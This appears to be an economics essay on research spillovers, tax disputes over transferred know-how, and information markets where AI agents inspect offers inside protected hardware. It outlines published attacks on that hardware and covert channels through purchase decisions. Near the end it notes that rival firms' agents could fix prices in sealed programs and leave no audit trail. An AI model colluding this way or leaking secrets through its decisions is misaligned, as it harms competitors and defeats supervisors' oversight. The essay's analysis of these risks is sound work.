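In economics, spillovers are the benefits of research that reach people who did not pay for it, and they are usually large. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. He compared productivity growth with profits in nonfarm American businesses from 1948 to 2001. Faster productivity growth did not bring much higher profits, because most of the gains went to customers through lower prices.

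Two estimates lie behind the 2.2%. Innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and competition then wears away their extra profits by about 20% a year. If the gain to society lasts indefinitely, a simplified version of the calculation is

share kept = α × ρ / (ρ + λ),

where α is the share captured at first, λ is the rate at which the extra profits shrink, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later gains count for less. With α = 0.07, λ = 0.20 and ρ = 0.09, the share is 2.2%. The 9% discount rate is the value this simplified formula needs to match Nordhaus's result. If AI let competitors catch up faster, so that λ rose to 0.50, the share would fall to about 1.1%.

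The estimate of the share innovators keep may be too low for research that companies pay for themselves. Productivity also grows because of education and publicly funded science, and counting those gains as the innovators' work makes their share look smaller.

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen took a different approach in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), a study of about 700 American companies between 1981 and 2001. A company's research can help others that use similar technology, but it can also take customers from rivals. To separate the effects, they measured how close companies were in technology, using their patents, and how close they were in the market, using their sales. Intel and IBM, for example, used similar technology but mostly sold different products. The research available to company i from others was

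outside researchᵢ = Σⱼ closenessᵢⱼ × Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the accumulated research spending of company j. Closeness runs from 0, for companies with no patents in the same fields, to 1, for companies with identical mixes. If one company's patents are half in chips and half in software and another's are all in chips, their closeness is about 0.71, so $100 million of research by the second adds $71 million to the first's pool.

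Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated that additional research returns about 55% to society, compared with about 21% to the company that paid for it. Companies in a promising field might all do well at once without learning from each other, so the study used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which change a company's research spending for reasons unrelated to how promising its field is.

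By that measure the company's return is 38% of society's, far more than Nordhaus's 2.2%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Nordhaus estimated companies' share of all the value from past innovation, including savings that reach consumers over many years. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated the return on a little more research and counted mainly the effects on other companies' output. Both findings imply that much of the value of research comes from it spreading beyond the company that did it.

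A boundary that stops research from leaving can therefore be expensive. Suppose a result is worth $100 million to society, of which the innovator keeps $2.2 million. A tighter boundary doubles the innovator's share to $4.4 million but slows the spread of the result, reducing its total value to $90 million. Society then gains only if the higher reward leads to at least 11% more such results, before counting the cost of the extra research.

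These averages are a poor guide to a method for breaking encryption that people still use, because thieves would be among the first to benefit from its release. That danger should shrink as users move to the newer standards, although messages already intercepted and stored would stay exposed. Withholding the method for a few years could prevent much of the harm and still let other researchers learn from it later.

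## Know-how moved between countries inside multinational firms

Tax officials have spent decades putting prices on know-how that nobody sold on a market. In 1928 Congress let the US Treasury reallocate income between related businesses, and Treasury regulations have used an arm's-length standard for this since 1935. Most countries now apply the same standard. Its track record is a guide to whether anyone could price value that leaves an agent economy without payment.

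### A company as a closed economy

A multinational group consists of legally separate companies under common control. These companies can pass patents, code and methods to one another at prices the group's managers choose. Payments between members cancel out in the group's combined accounts, so a low price costs the group nothing.

A government can lose a lot of tax revenue when a multinational transfers know-how to a foreign affiliate for less than it is worth. Suppose an American parent has written software that will earn large profits abroad, and an unrelated buyer would pay $800 million for the foreign rights. The parent instead transfers them for $200 million to an affiliate in a country that taxes profits at 12.5%. It reports $600 million too little income, so at a 21% tax rate the United States loses $126 million. The affiliate collects the future foreign profits, and the parent keeps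 using the software at home because software is nonrival.

The parent's shareholders lose nothing when know-how moves within the firm, unlike the owner of a copied skill package. But the officials still have to work out what an independent buyer would have paid for the know-how, which was never for sale.

### Amazon's technology in Luxembourg

In 2005 and 2006 Amazon moved its European business under a holding company in Luxembourg. That company agreed to pay a share of Amazon's future research costs and became co-owner of the results. It also owed a "buy-in" payment for what Amazon had already developed, mainly website technology, trademarks and European customer data. Amazon set the buy-in at $254.5 million over seven years, with a present value of $217 million. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) put it at $3.6 billion and later reduced that to $3.468 billion, according to the appeal ruling,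 *Amazon.com, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019).

The IRS used discounted cash flow, which in simplified form is

value = Σₜ profitₜ / (1 + r)^t,

where r is the discount rate and the sum has no final year. The IRS essentially valued the whole European business this way and subtracted its physical assets.

Amazon valued each group of assets separately, using the royalties that unrelated companies pay for similar things:

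value = Σₜ royalty rate × salesₜ × share still usefulₜ / (1 + r)^t.

This sum stops when the asset is obsolete.

Suppose the affiliate expects sales of $1 billion and profits of $100 million every year, and r is 10%. Discounted cash flow gives a value of $100 million/0.10 = $1,000 million. If similar software earns a royalty of 3% of sales, and the royalty shrinks in equal yearly steps, reaching zero after the seventh year, the second formula gives about $91 million. The two methods can therefore give values that differ elevenfold from the same sales forecast. About half of the $1,000 million comes from profits after the seventh year.

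The real gap had a similar cause. About 58% of the IRS's figure, roughly $2 billion, came from cash flows from 2012 onwards, according to *Byrnes Analysis of the 200 Page Amazon Decision*. Amazon argued that its January 2005 website technology would have had little value left by then because newer code would have replaced it. The Luxembourg company was already paying for its share of that newer code.

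In 2017, after a six-week trial with 30 expert witnesses, the US Tax Court chose Amazon's general method but not all of its figures. Deloitte's *US Tax Court sides with Amazon in intangibles transfer case* (2017) describes a royalty of 3.05% for the website technology, declining over seven years, and 0.75% for trademarks over 20 years. The total came to about $779 million, three times what Amazon had reported but less than a quarter of what the IRS wanted. Cash flows from 2012 onwards account for about three-quarters of the difference between the court's figure and the IRS's.

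The legal question was which assets Amazon had to charge for. The regulations then in force listed patents, know-how, copyrights, trademarks, methods, programs, customer lists and "other similar items". The IRS wanted to include the value of a trained workforce, goodwill, opportunities for growth and Amazon's "culture of innovation". The Tax Court objected that nobody can buy or sell these separately from the business. The appeals court found the wording ambiguous but agreed with the Tax Court, because the drafting history suggested that it covered only assets a company could transfer on their own.

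Tax Notes points out that this distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a business's cash flows aren't divided by legal category and there is no obvious way to subtract the value of assets that nobody can value directly. The same problem arises with an agent system, since its success depends on its model, harness, tools and skills together.

### Facebook's technology in Ireland

Facebook, now Meta, made a similar arrangement with its Irish subsidiary in September 2010. The subsidiary received rights to Facebook's technology, brand and user relationships everywhere except the United States and Canada. Facebook valued the package at $6.3 billion, while the IRS valued it at $19.945 billion.

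The U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) was the first ruling under broader regulations from 2009. This time the court accepted the IRS's general method, which compares two ways for the subsidiary to do business:

payment = present value of profits from sharing development costs − present value of profits from licensing the technology.

The payment leaves the subsidiary no better off than if it had taken the licence. But the court rejected several of the IRS's inputs, and the three main changes all lowered the price.

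| Input | IRS | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue | Included sources other than advertising and Facebook's virtual currency | Excluded those sources |
| Discount rate for the shared business | 14.44% | 17.7% |
| Return for selling advertising under a licence | Costs plus 8% | Costs plus 13.9% |

Over long periods, a difference of a few percentage points in the discount rate greatly changes present value. A payment of $1,000 due in ten years is worth about $260 today at 14.44% and about $196 at 17.7%.

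With the court's inputs, the IRS expert's model gave $7.786 billion. The company's figure was about $1.5 billion too low, but the IRS had asked for an increase of more than $13 billion. Stephen Curtis of Cross Border Analytics counts this as the third case, after Veritas and Amazon, in which the taxpayer defeated most or all of the increase the IRS sought.

The evidence behind the court's figure was weaker than its four-digit precision implies. Facebook's main valuation expert put the package at $8.6 billion in a first report, $8.0 billion in a rebuttal and $5.9 billion at trial. The judge used the IRS expert's spreadsheet while admitting that "we do not have a detailed understanding of the model's inner workings". Even with the inputs settled, Facebook calculated about $7.79 billion in August 2025 and the IRS about $8.24 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads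 in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025).

Neither side could appeal until the court entered a final decision on the tax due. It had not done so when Meta published its annual report for 2025, according to the report's tax note, *Income Taxes*. Any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which decided Amazon's appeal.

An arm's-length price is easiest to find when unrelated companies make similar deals. The Tax Court noted that for highly profitable intangibles such deals "simply do not occur in normal business settings". A company that owns the technology behind a leading social network has little reason to sell it to an unrelated company. Anthropic likewise refuses to sell Claude's answers for training a competitor, so there is no market price for that use either.

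### Who gets the profit

Lawmakers closed the gap that Amazon had used. Callahan wrote that the IRS would have won under either the 2009 regulations or a 2017 change to the law. The statute now covers goodwill, a workforce in place and any other item whose value does not come from physical property or an individual's services. This broad definition would probably cover an agent's skills, even if no one had written them down.

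In 2015 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its transfer pricing guidelines, which many countries follow, so that legally owning an intangible asset such as a patent no longer entitles a company to all the profit from it. The division of profit within a group now depends on which members develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit the asset, and which control the risks.

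Suppose a Bermuda company with no staff holds a patent, pays for the research and collects the royalties, while engineers and managers in Germany do the work and make the decisions. Under the OECD test, most of the profit belongs in Germany. The Bermuda company can expect a return on the money it provided, but only a risk-free return if nobody there controls the financial risk.

American rules can produce a different result. One of Facebook's two Irish companies had no employees and the other had nearly 200. The IRS argued that they had too little capital to carry the risks of developing and selling the technology. The Tax Court considered this irrelevant because the Irish companies had committed to bearing those risks and sharing the costs, as the regulations required.

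Parts of the OECD test could be easier to apply in an agent economy than they are for a tax office, because software can record which agent wrote, corrected or used a skill. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the credit among the agents' owner, the developer of their model and whoever supplied the data. Where the work happened would matter little, since a company can move its agents to servers in another country within minutes.

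### Using later profits as evidence

Valuing new technology is hard partly because the company knows more about its prospects than the tax authority does. The OECD addresses this with a rule for "hard-to-value intangibles", which applies if, at the time of the transfer, there were no reliable comparable deals and the forecasts or assumptions behind the price were highly uncertain. The authority may then treat later profits as presumptive evidence that the original price was wrong.

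Judging a price by hindsight can be unfair. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of earning $1 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Ignoring the delay, a fair price before the trial is $100 million. If the drug succeeds, that price looks ten times too low. A tax authority that raised the price to $1 billion after every success, but never lowered it after a failure, would tax firms on an average price of 0.1 × $1,000 million + 0.9 × $100 million = $190 million, almost twice the fair price.

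The OECD rule therefore has exemptions. A company can defend its price by producing its original forecasts and showing that results differed from them because of an unforeseeable event, or a possibility it had given a reasonable probability. The authority also leaves the price alone if the difference between forecasts and results would change the price by no more than 20%.

The United States has required since 1986 that payments for intangibles be "commensurate with the income" they produce. Under the 2009 regulations, the IRS can adjust the payments if a subsidiary's results are too far from what it invested. The ratio is

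return ratio = present value of the subsidiary's profits / present value of its investment.

The normal range for the ratio of earnings to investment is 0.667 to 1.5. If a subsidiary has invested $8 billion and earned $14 billion, both in present value, its ratio is 1.75 and the IRS may intervene.

The Facebook ruling did not stop the IRS from using this power. According to TaxProf Blog's *Facebook Decision Enables IRS To Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025), Curtis and two co-authors warned in August 2025 that Meta's victory could prove Pyrrhic for that reason. A month later the IRS demanded $15.89 billion in additional tax for 2017 to 2019, and the largest issue was the same 2010 transfer. Meta contested the whole demand in December, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025).

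The price of the transfer is still in dispute more than 16 years later. Meta calls the IRS's adjustment an attempt at a "do-over" (Law360, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). It can point to a passage in the 2025 opinion suggesting that a price set by the court would also count as arm's-length under the later-profits rule, though the judge added that the question was not yet ripe. The IRS maintains that the opinion does not bar such adjustments (Moses, 2026, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*). It has also urged the court to uphold the regulations, arguing that the Ninth Circuit has already rejected Meta's objections (Law360, *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*).

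### How much profit still moves

The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2022. That was 35% of the profits they booked outside their home countries. The estimate builds on work by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, who compare foreign-owned companies in a haven with local ones. In simplified form,

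shifted profit = (foreign firms' profit per dollar of wages − local firms' profit per dollar of wages) × foreign firms' wages.

Suppose foreign-owned companies in a tax haven pay $10 billion in wages and earn $80 billion in profit, while local companies earn 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages. At the local rate, the foreign-owned companies would have earned $4 billion, so the method counts the other $76 billion as shifted. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman found that foreign-owned companies in Ireland earned about $8 of profit per dollar of wages in 2015.

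The method can overcount, because some foreign companies are more profitable than local ones for ordinary reasons. The total also includes profit that groups move through internal loans and the pricing of ordinary goods, so only part of it concerns know-how.

Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson found double counting, another source of exaggeration, in the American survey data behind many estimates. If a Bermuda holding company owns a Dutch business that earns $100 million, the data can count that profit in both the Netherlands and Bermuda. Correcting for this reduced one estimate of US revenue lost to profit shifting from 30–45% of corporate tax receipts to 4–8%. The correction does not carry over directly to the worldwide total, which also draws on other data. But if experts with access to official statistics can disagree this much, an estimate of all the value leaving an agent economy would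 be very uncertain.

### Charging for a skill after it has left

A tax authority can reprice a technology transfer within a multinational years later because it knows which affiliate received the technology, can examine the group's accounts and can enforce a legal duty to pay. These three conditions are seldom all met when a skill or strategy leaves an agent economy.

| How it leaves | Known recipient | Accounts open to inspection | Duty to pay more later |
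|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a foreign affiliate of the same group | Yes | Yes, to tax authorities | Yes, in tax |
| Licence with a royalty based on results | Yes | As far as the contract allows | Yes, to the owner |
| Customer learns a method from work it bought | Usually | No | Only if the contract creates one |
| Distillation through false accounts | Not at first | No | Perhaps damages, after a lawsuit |
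| Rival works out a bidding strategy by watching | Sometimes | No | No |

An operator could create the missing conditions for its own members. It could verify who they are, make them accept royalties on skills they take away, and hold a deposit in case they don't pay. It could also require each side to record its forecast when a skill is transferred, which would reduce later arguments about what anyone could have foreseen.

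The accounts would still need interpretation. Suppose a company processes 100,000 customs forms a year, and each one its agent gets wrong costs $30. The agent gets 60% right. Either a licensed skill or a newer model would raise this to 80%, and both together would raise it to 85%. If the company counts the skill's benefit first, the skill prevents 20,000 errors and saves $600,000 a year. If it counts the model's benefit first, the skill prevents only 5,000 more errors and saves $150,000. A 20% royalty on the skill's savings could therefore be $120,000 or $30,000.

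The company can measure these rates by running its agent with and without the skill, whereas tax officials cannot observe how Facebook would have performed without the technology it sent to Ireland. But the owner of the skill can see the results only if the company cooperates, and a company that copied the skill secretly has no reason to do so.

The cost of a dispute also matters. A trial with 30 expert witnesses can make sense when billions of dollars are at stake, but the company in the earlier example that copied a report-analysis service saved less than $18,000 in its first year, which would not pay for one expert.

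## Protected hardware that lets agents inspect information before paying

Putting a price on know-how after it has left takes years and expensive experts. An agent economy could instead set the price beforehand by letting buyers examine information they cannot keep. This is possible because software, unlike a human buyer, can delete what it has read.

### Arrow's paradox

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described why information is hard to sell. Buyers don't know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. For example, if a laboratory tells a company whether a chemical process works before being paid, the company can use the answer for free, but if the laboratory withholds the answer, the company can't distinguish a real test result from a guess.

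Arrow suggested that buyers might fall back on the average value of similar information in the past. If one such verdict in ten is worth $30 million and the rest are worthless, a buyer would offer at most $3 million for any of them. Sellers of worthless verdicts would accept, while the owner of a good one might keep it.

Legal rights over the information help only partly, because using information tends to reveal it. In Arrow's example, one inventor finds that a metal resists high heat, and a second inventor then examines chemically related metals. The second inventor is using the discovery, but a patent law that charged for such uses would be impossibly complex.

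A buyer can send a copy of an AI agent to read the information and decide whether to buy. The system then erases the copy, and the buyer receives the information only after paying. Schlegel and Sun (2025) analyse this in *Conditional Recall* using an imaginary pill that makes a player forget chosen facts. The other players can see the player take the pill, which matters because a seller will show a secret only if the promise to forget is credible.

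### A market where agents read and forget

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market called the Information Bazaar, which sold passages from 725 research papers about language models. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with priced offers that included the full text. Ranking programs cut the offers to three. A language model read them and chose which to buy, and the market's software erased the rest from the agent's memory. The agent could then ask follow-up questions, but it had to write its final answer using only purchased passages.

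The researchers generated each question from a single passage, so they knew which passage answered it. They compared agents that could read the offers with agents that saw only paper and section titles. GPT-4 bought the right passage and nothing else about 17% more often when it could read the offers. The increase was 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 agents also gave better final answers when they could inspect the offers, especially at higher spending. Without inspection, their answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about $50 in market credits.

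These models date from 2023, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current agents. Sellers also could not adjust their prices, which depended on how often other researchers cited the paper's first author, and newer models would not remove that limitation. The experiment therefore shows that inspection helps buyers choose, but not that it gets sellers a fair price. The sellers also had to trust the market's operator to erase what the agents had read.

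Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) point out in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* that an agent can read an offer in full and still misjudge it. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller has a report that would raise the estimate to 40%, and a correction that would then lower it to 20%. The report looks more valuable without the correction, so the seller leaves the correction out.

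Their remedy is to let the inspecting agent return to the market and buy information about the offer before deciding. A rival seller could then profit by selling a correction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such markets. The design improves the agent's judgement but leaves open what would stop the server's operator from keeping the information.

### A sale that completes or disappears

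*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the trusted operator with protected hardware. An inventor's agent reveals the invention to an investor's agent inside a sealed program, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor, and if either refuses, it deletes everything.

In their model, an invention is worth ω with the investor's backing and α₀ω if the inventor develops it alone, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. Without protection, the investor can take whatever the inventor discloses and pay nothing. The inventor therefore discloses nothing and keeps α₀ω, and the investor gets 0. Inside the sealed program, the agents choose the price P that maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

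(P − α₀ω) × (ω − P).

The solution is P = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2. If an invention is worth $10 million with backing (ω) and $4 million without (α₀ω), then θ is 0.7 and the price P is $7 million. Each side ends up $3 million better off than with no deal.

According to the paper's main theorem, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and a sale at this price, if the agents serve their users perfectly and the hardware is secure enough for the value at stake. Payment records would then be unusually informative, because both agents had seen the invention when they agreed on the $7 million.

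Stephenson and colleagues explain why zero-knowledge proofs cannot fully replace inspection. A buyer might demand proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds and burns little petrol, pay for it, and receive an elephant. The proofs would be correct, but the buyer would not have known to ask how much water it drinks. Rivals would also learn from a proof that the invention is possible, which can be enough to start them searching for it, as in the Navier–Stokes case.

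The scheme tolerates some mistakes by the agents because the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low and a budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay. If the best possible invention is worth 1 and θ = 0.6, the investor still gains on average until payment errors reach 0.6 in either direction. Without the budget limit, the gain disappears at errors of 0.4.

But the model assumes the errors are random and average zero. A dishonest seller could write a description designed to make the investor's agent overpay every time. The budget would limit the loss on each deal, but the investor could still lose money overall.

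*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether agents disclose as much as the theorem predicts. Ten models each played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention, and a judge model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed.

| What the inventor's agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| It was not in protected hardware | 0.30 |
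| It was in protected hardware, with no means of checking | 0.45 |
| It was in protected hardware, and a check passed | 0.47 |
| It was in protected hardware, but a check failed | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check, but a passed check had mixed effects, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score from 0.24 to 0.64 and cutting GPT-4o's by 0.53. The agents were also too trusting, since an unsupported claim of security raised average disclosure by almost half. The test scored only one reply, so the agents might have revealed more later in a negotiation. Still, an average score of 0.47 is far from full disclosure, and secure hardware achieves little if the agents inside it withhold information.

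### How the hardware check works

Protected hardware, technically called a trusted execution environment, is an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, this protection is meant to hold even against someone who controls all the other software on the machine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell server chips with such features.

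A remote seller also needs evidence that the protected area contains the program that deletes unsold inventions, not one that saves them. Remote attestation provides this evidence. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program and uses a secret key to sign a report containing the fingerprint. The seller compares the fingerprint with that of the published program and checks the signature. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that the signature check relies on a chain of certificates leading back to Intel or AMD.

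### The attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, they placed a device between a server's processor and memory and recorded the data passing through. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines. They could also use such keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

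The processors encrypt their memory, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from the pattern. Another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, uses a similar device to map several memory addresses to one physical location and extracts secrets through the overlap.

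With a stolen attestation key, the machine's owner could run a program that saves every invention and sign a report stating that the deleting program is running. The seller's check would succeed, so the seller's agent would disclose more.

Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. *TEE Anchor* notes that a real remedy requires changes to the processor. Both attacks require someone to install a device in the machine, which is harder in a guarded data centre, so the investor should not host the machine. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding "proof of cloud" to protect against physical access, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about assuring users that a protected machine runs in a data centre. But an inventor who relies on a data centre's guards must again trust its operator, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

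Guards do not protect against software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on the first AMD processors to use the company's current protection system. These processors sign reports with keys tied to the firmware version, so a report also shows whether the machine is up to date. An attacker who can run code on outdated firmware can extract the secret from which the processor derives those keys.

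### How large a secret the hardware can protect

Stephenson and colleagues expected some breaches and suggested splitting an invention among five providers so that any three could reconstruct it. Stealing it does not pay if

(1 − q) × ω/3 ≤ q × C,

where q is the chance that someone detects the three conspirators and C is the penalty each would suffer. They estimate q at 4.4% and C at $7.5 billion, which makes secrets worth up to about $1 billion safe.

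They call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result depends heavily on them. One is that a conspiracy is easier to detect than separate breaches. If each provider instead had an independent 0.5% chance of detection, q would be 1.5% and the limit would fall to about $340 million. To get the $7.5 billion, they also assume that detection destroys a provider's entire business in confidential computing.

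TEE.fail weakens the estimate further because a technician with $1,000 of equipment could carry out the attack without having a $7.5 billion business to lose. Splitting the secret among five providers also protects it less if their processors all have the same flaw.

### What a decision can reveal

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a problem that even perfect hardware would not remove. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. The computer can stop the program from sending messages, sharing files or remembering anything between jobs. But the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that even a bill in a restricted format could carry "a few bits or tens of bits". The program can also signal by varying how hard it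 works the computer, if the owner has another program running there to observe the changes.

In an information market, the buyer's inspecting agent is the program that might leak, and the seller is the customer whose data is at risk. Suppose a seller charges $20 million for a verdict on whether a chemical process works and $50 for an ordinary price list. The buyer's agent reads both and declines the verdict, but it buys the price list only if the process works. The buyer learns the verdict from whether the agent bought the list. This costs at most $50, and the payment records show either a small purchase or nothing.

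Lampson proposed letting the customer determine the bill in advance from published prices, so that the program could not encode anything in it. This would not work for a purchase decision, because a seller who determined the buyer's decision would always choose a sale. A useful decision has to depend on the information, so it will usually reveal something about that information. The operator can prevent the price-list trick by sending a separate copy of the agent to inspect each item, but it can only limit how much the decisions reveal.

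### Counting the answers

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024, which is enough to identify one secret price among 1,000.

Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,000. An agent has seen this price, and an outsider may ask the agent yes-or-no questions about it. The outsider first asks whether the price is above $500 and, if the answer is no, whether it is above $250. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining prices, so ten answers are enough to leave only one. The outsider can then offer that price.

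The number of answers needed grows with the length of the secret, but the value of a single bit depends on the decision it affects. The following figures assume 1,000 answers a day and uncompressed files.

| Secret | Yes-or-no answers needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chemical process works | 1 | Less than a day |
| One price among 1,000 | 10 | Less than a day |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | Less than a day |
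| A 9-kilobyte file of skill instructions | 72,000 | 72 days |
| A 60-megabyte codebase | 480 million | About 1,300 years |
| A 60-gigabyte model | 480 billion | About 1.3 million years |

A query limit therefore protects well against copying a codebase or a model one bit at a time, but it is nearly useless for the first three secrets. Even a limit of one question per customer would not protect the price, because an outsider with ten false accounts could ask one question from each. The limit also protects large files less well if the agent answers in ordinary text, which carries far more than one bit, or if the outsider wants to distil the model, which does not require an exact copy.

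Halving the range of possible values becomes expensive if each yes commits the buyer to a substantial purchase. This is an advantage of selling information through binding purchase decisions over letting agents answer free questions about it.

### The costs of inspection

The hardware itself adds little delay. Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Reading every offer takes longer than reading titles, and agents that consult the market about each offer add further rounds. To prevent agents from signalling through their timing, the system must also hold each reply until a fixed deadline. If most inspections take two seconds but the slowest takes 30, every buyer waits 30 seconds.

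Forgetting also makes it harder to serve a particular buyer well. An inspecting agent may not know that its user already has similar data or distrusts a certain laboratory. If the user supplies this background, the protected hardware has to keep that information secret as well as the seller's. An agent that remembers nothing will also keep reading the reports of a seller who offers worthless ones every week.

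*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a simpler market in which a buyer's agent pays small amounts to unlock information in stages. An agent shopping for a used car might spend £3 to £5 on its most important questions, then put £20 towards an independent condition report if the car still looks suitable. Sellers risk only a little information at each stage, and the market needs no special hardware. But sellers can tell from the purchases how serious the buyer is and what still worries them, much as they can from an agent's shopping behaviour. Sellers also can't sell a one-bit secret in stages.

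With protected hardware, everyone depends on a few chip makers. Sellers must trust the makers to guard their own signing keys and to disclose flaws promptly. A market operator can move to another cloud company fairly easily, but it has few alternatives if the processors are defective.

Sealed negotiations are also hard for outsiders to audit. Bottazzi and Park ran their test on ordinary machines to save time and money, and they do not know how to repeat it in real protected hardware, which would hide the replies they need to score. A supervisor would have the same difficulty, because a failed negotiation leaves no transcript and a sale might leave only the contract to inspect. Two rival companies could send their agents into a sealed program to agree on prices, and both could confirm through attestation that no evidence remained.

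A supervisor could approve only certain programs and use attestation to check that the agents run one of them. An approved program could search the conversation for signs of price-fixing before deleting it, though it would miss anything its programmers had not anticipated. It could instead keep an encrypted transcript that investigators can open with a court order. Sellers would then have to trust whoever held the decryption keys, and anyone who stole those keys could read the inventions that the program was supposed to delete.
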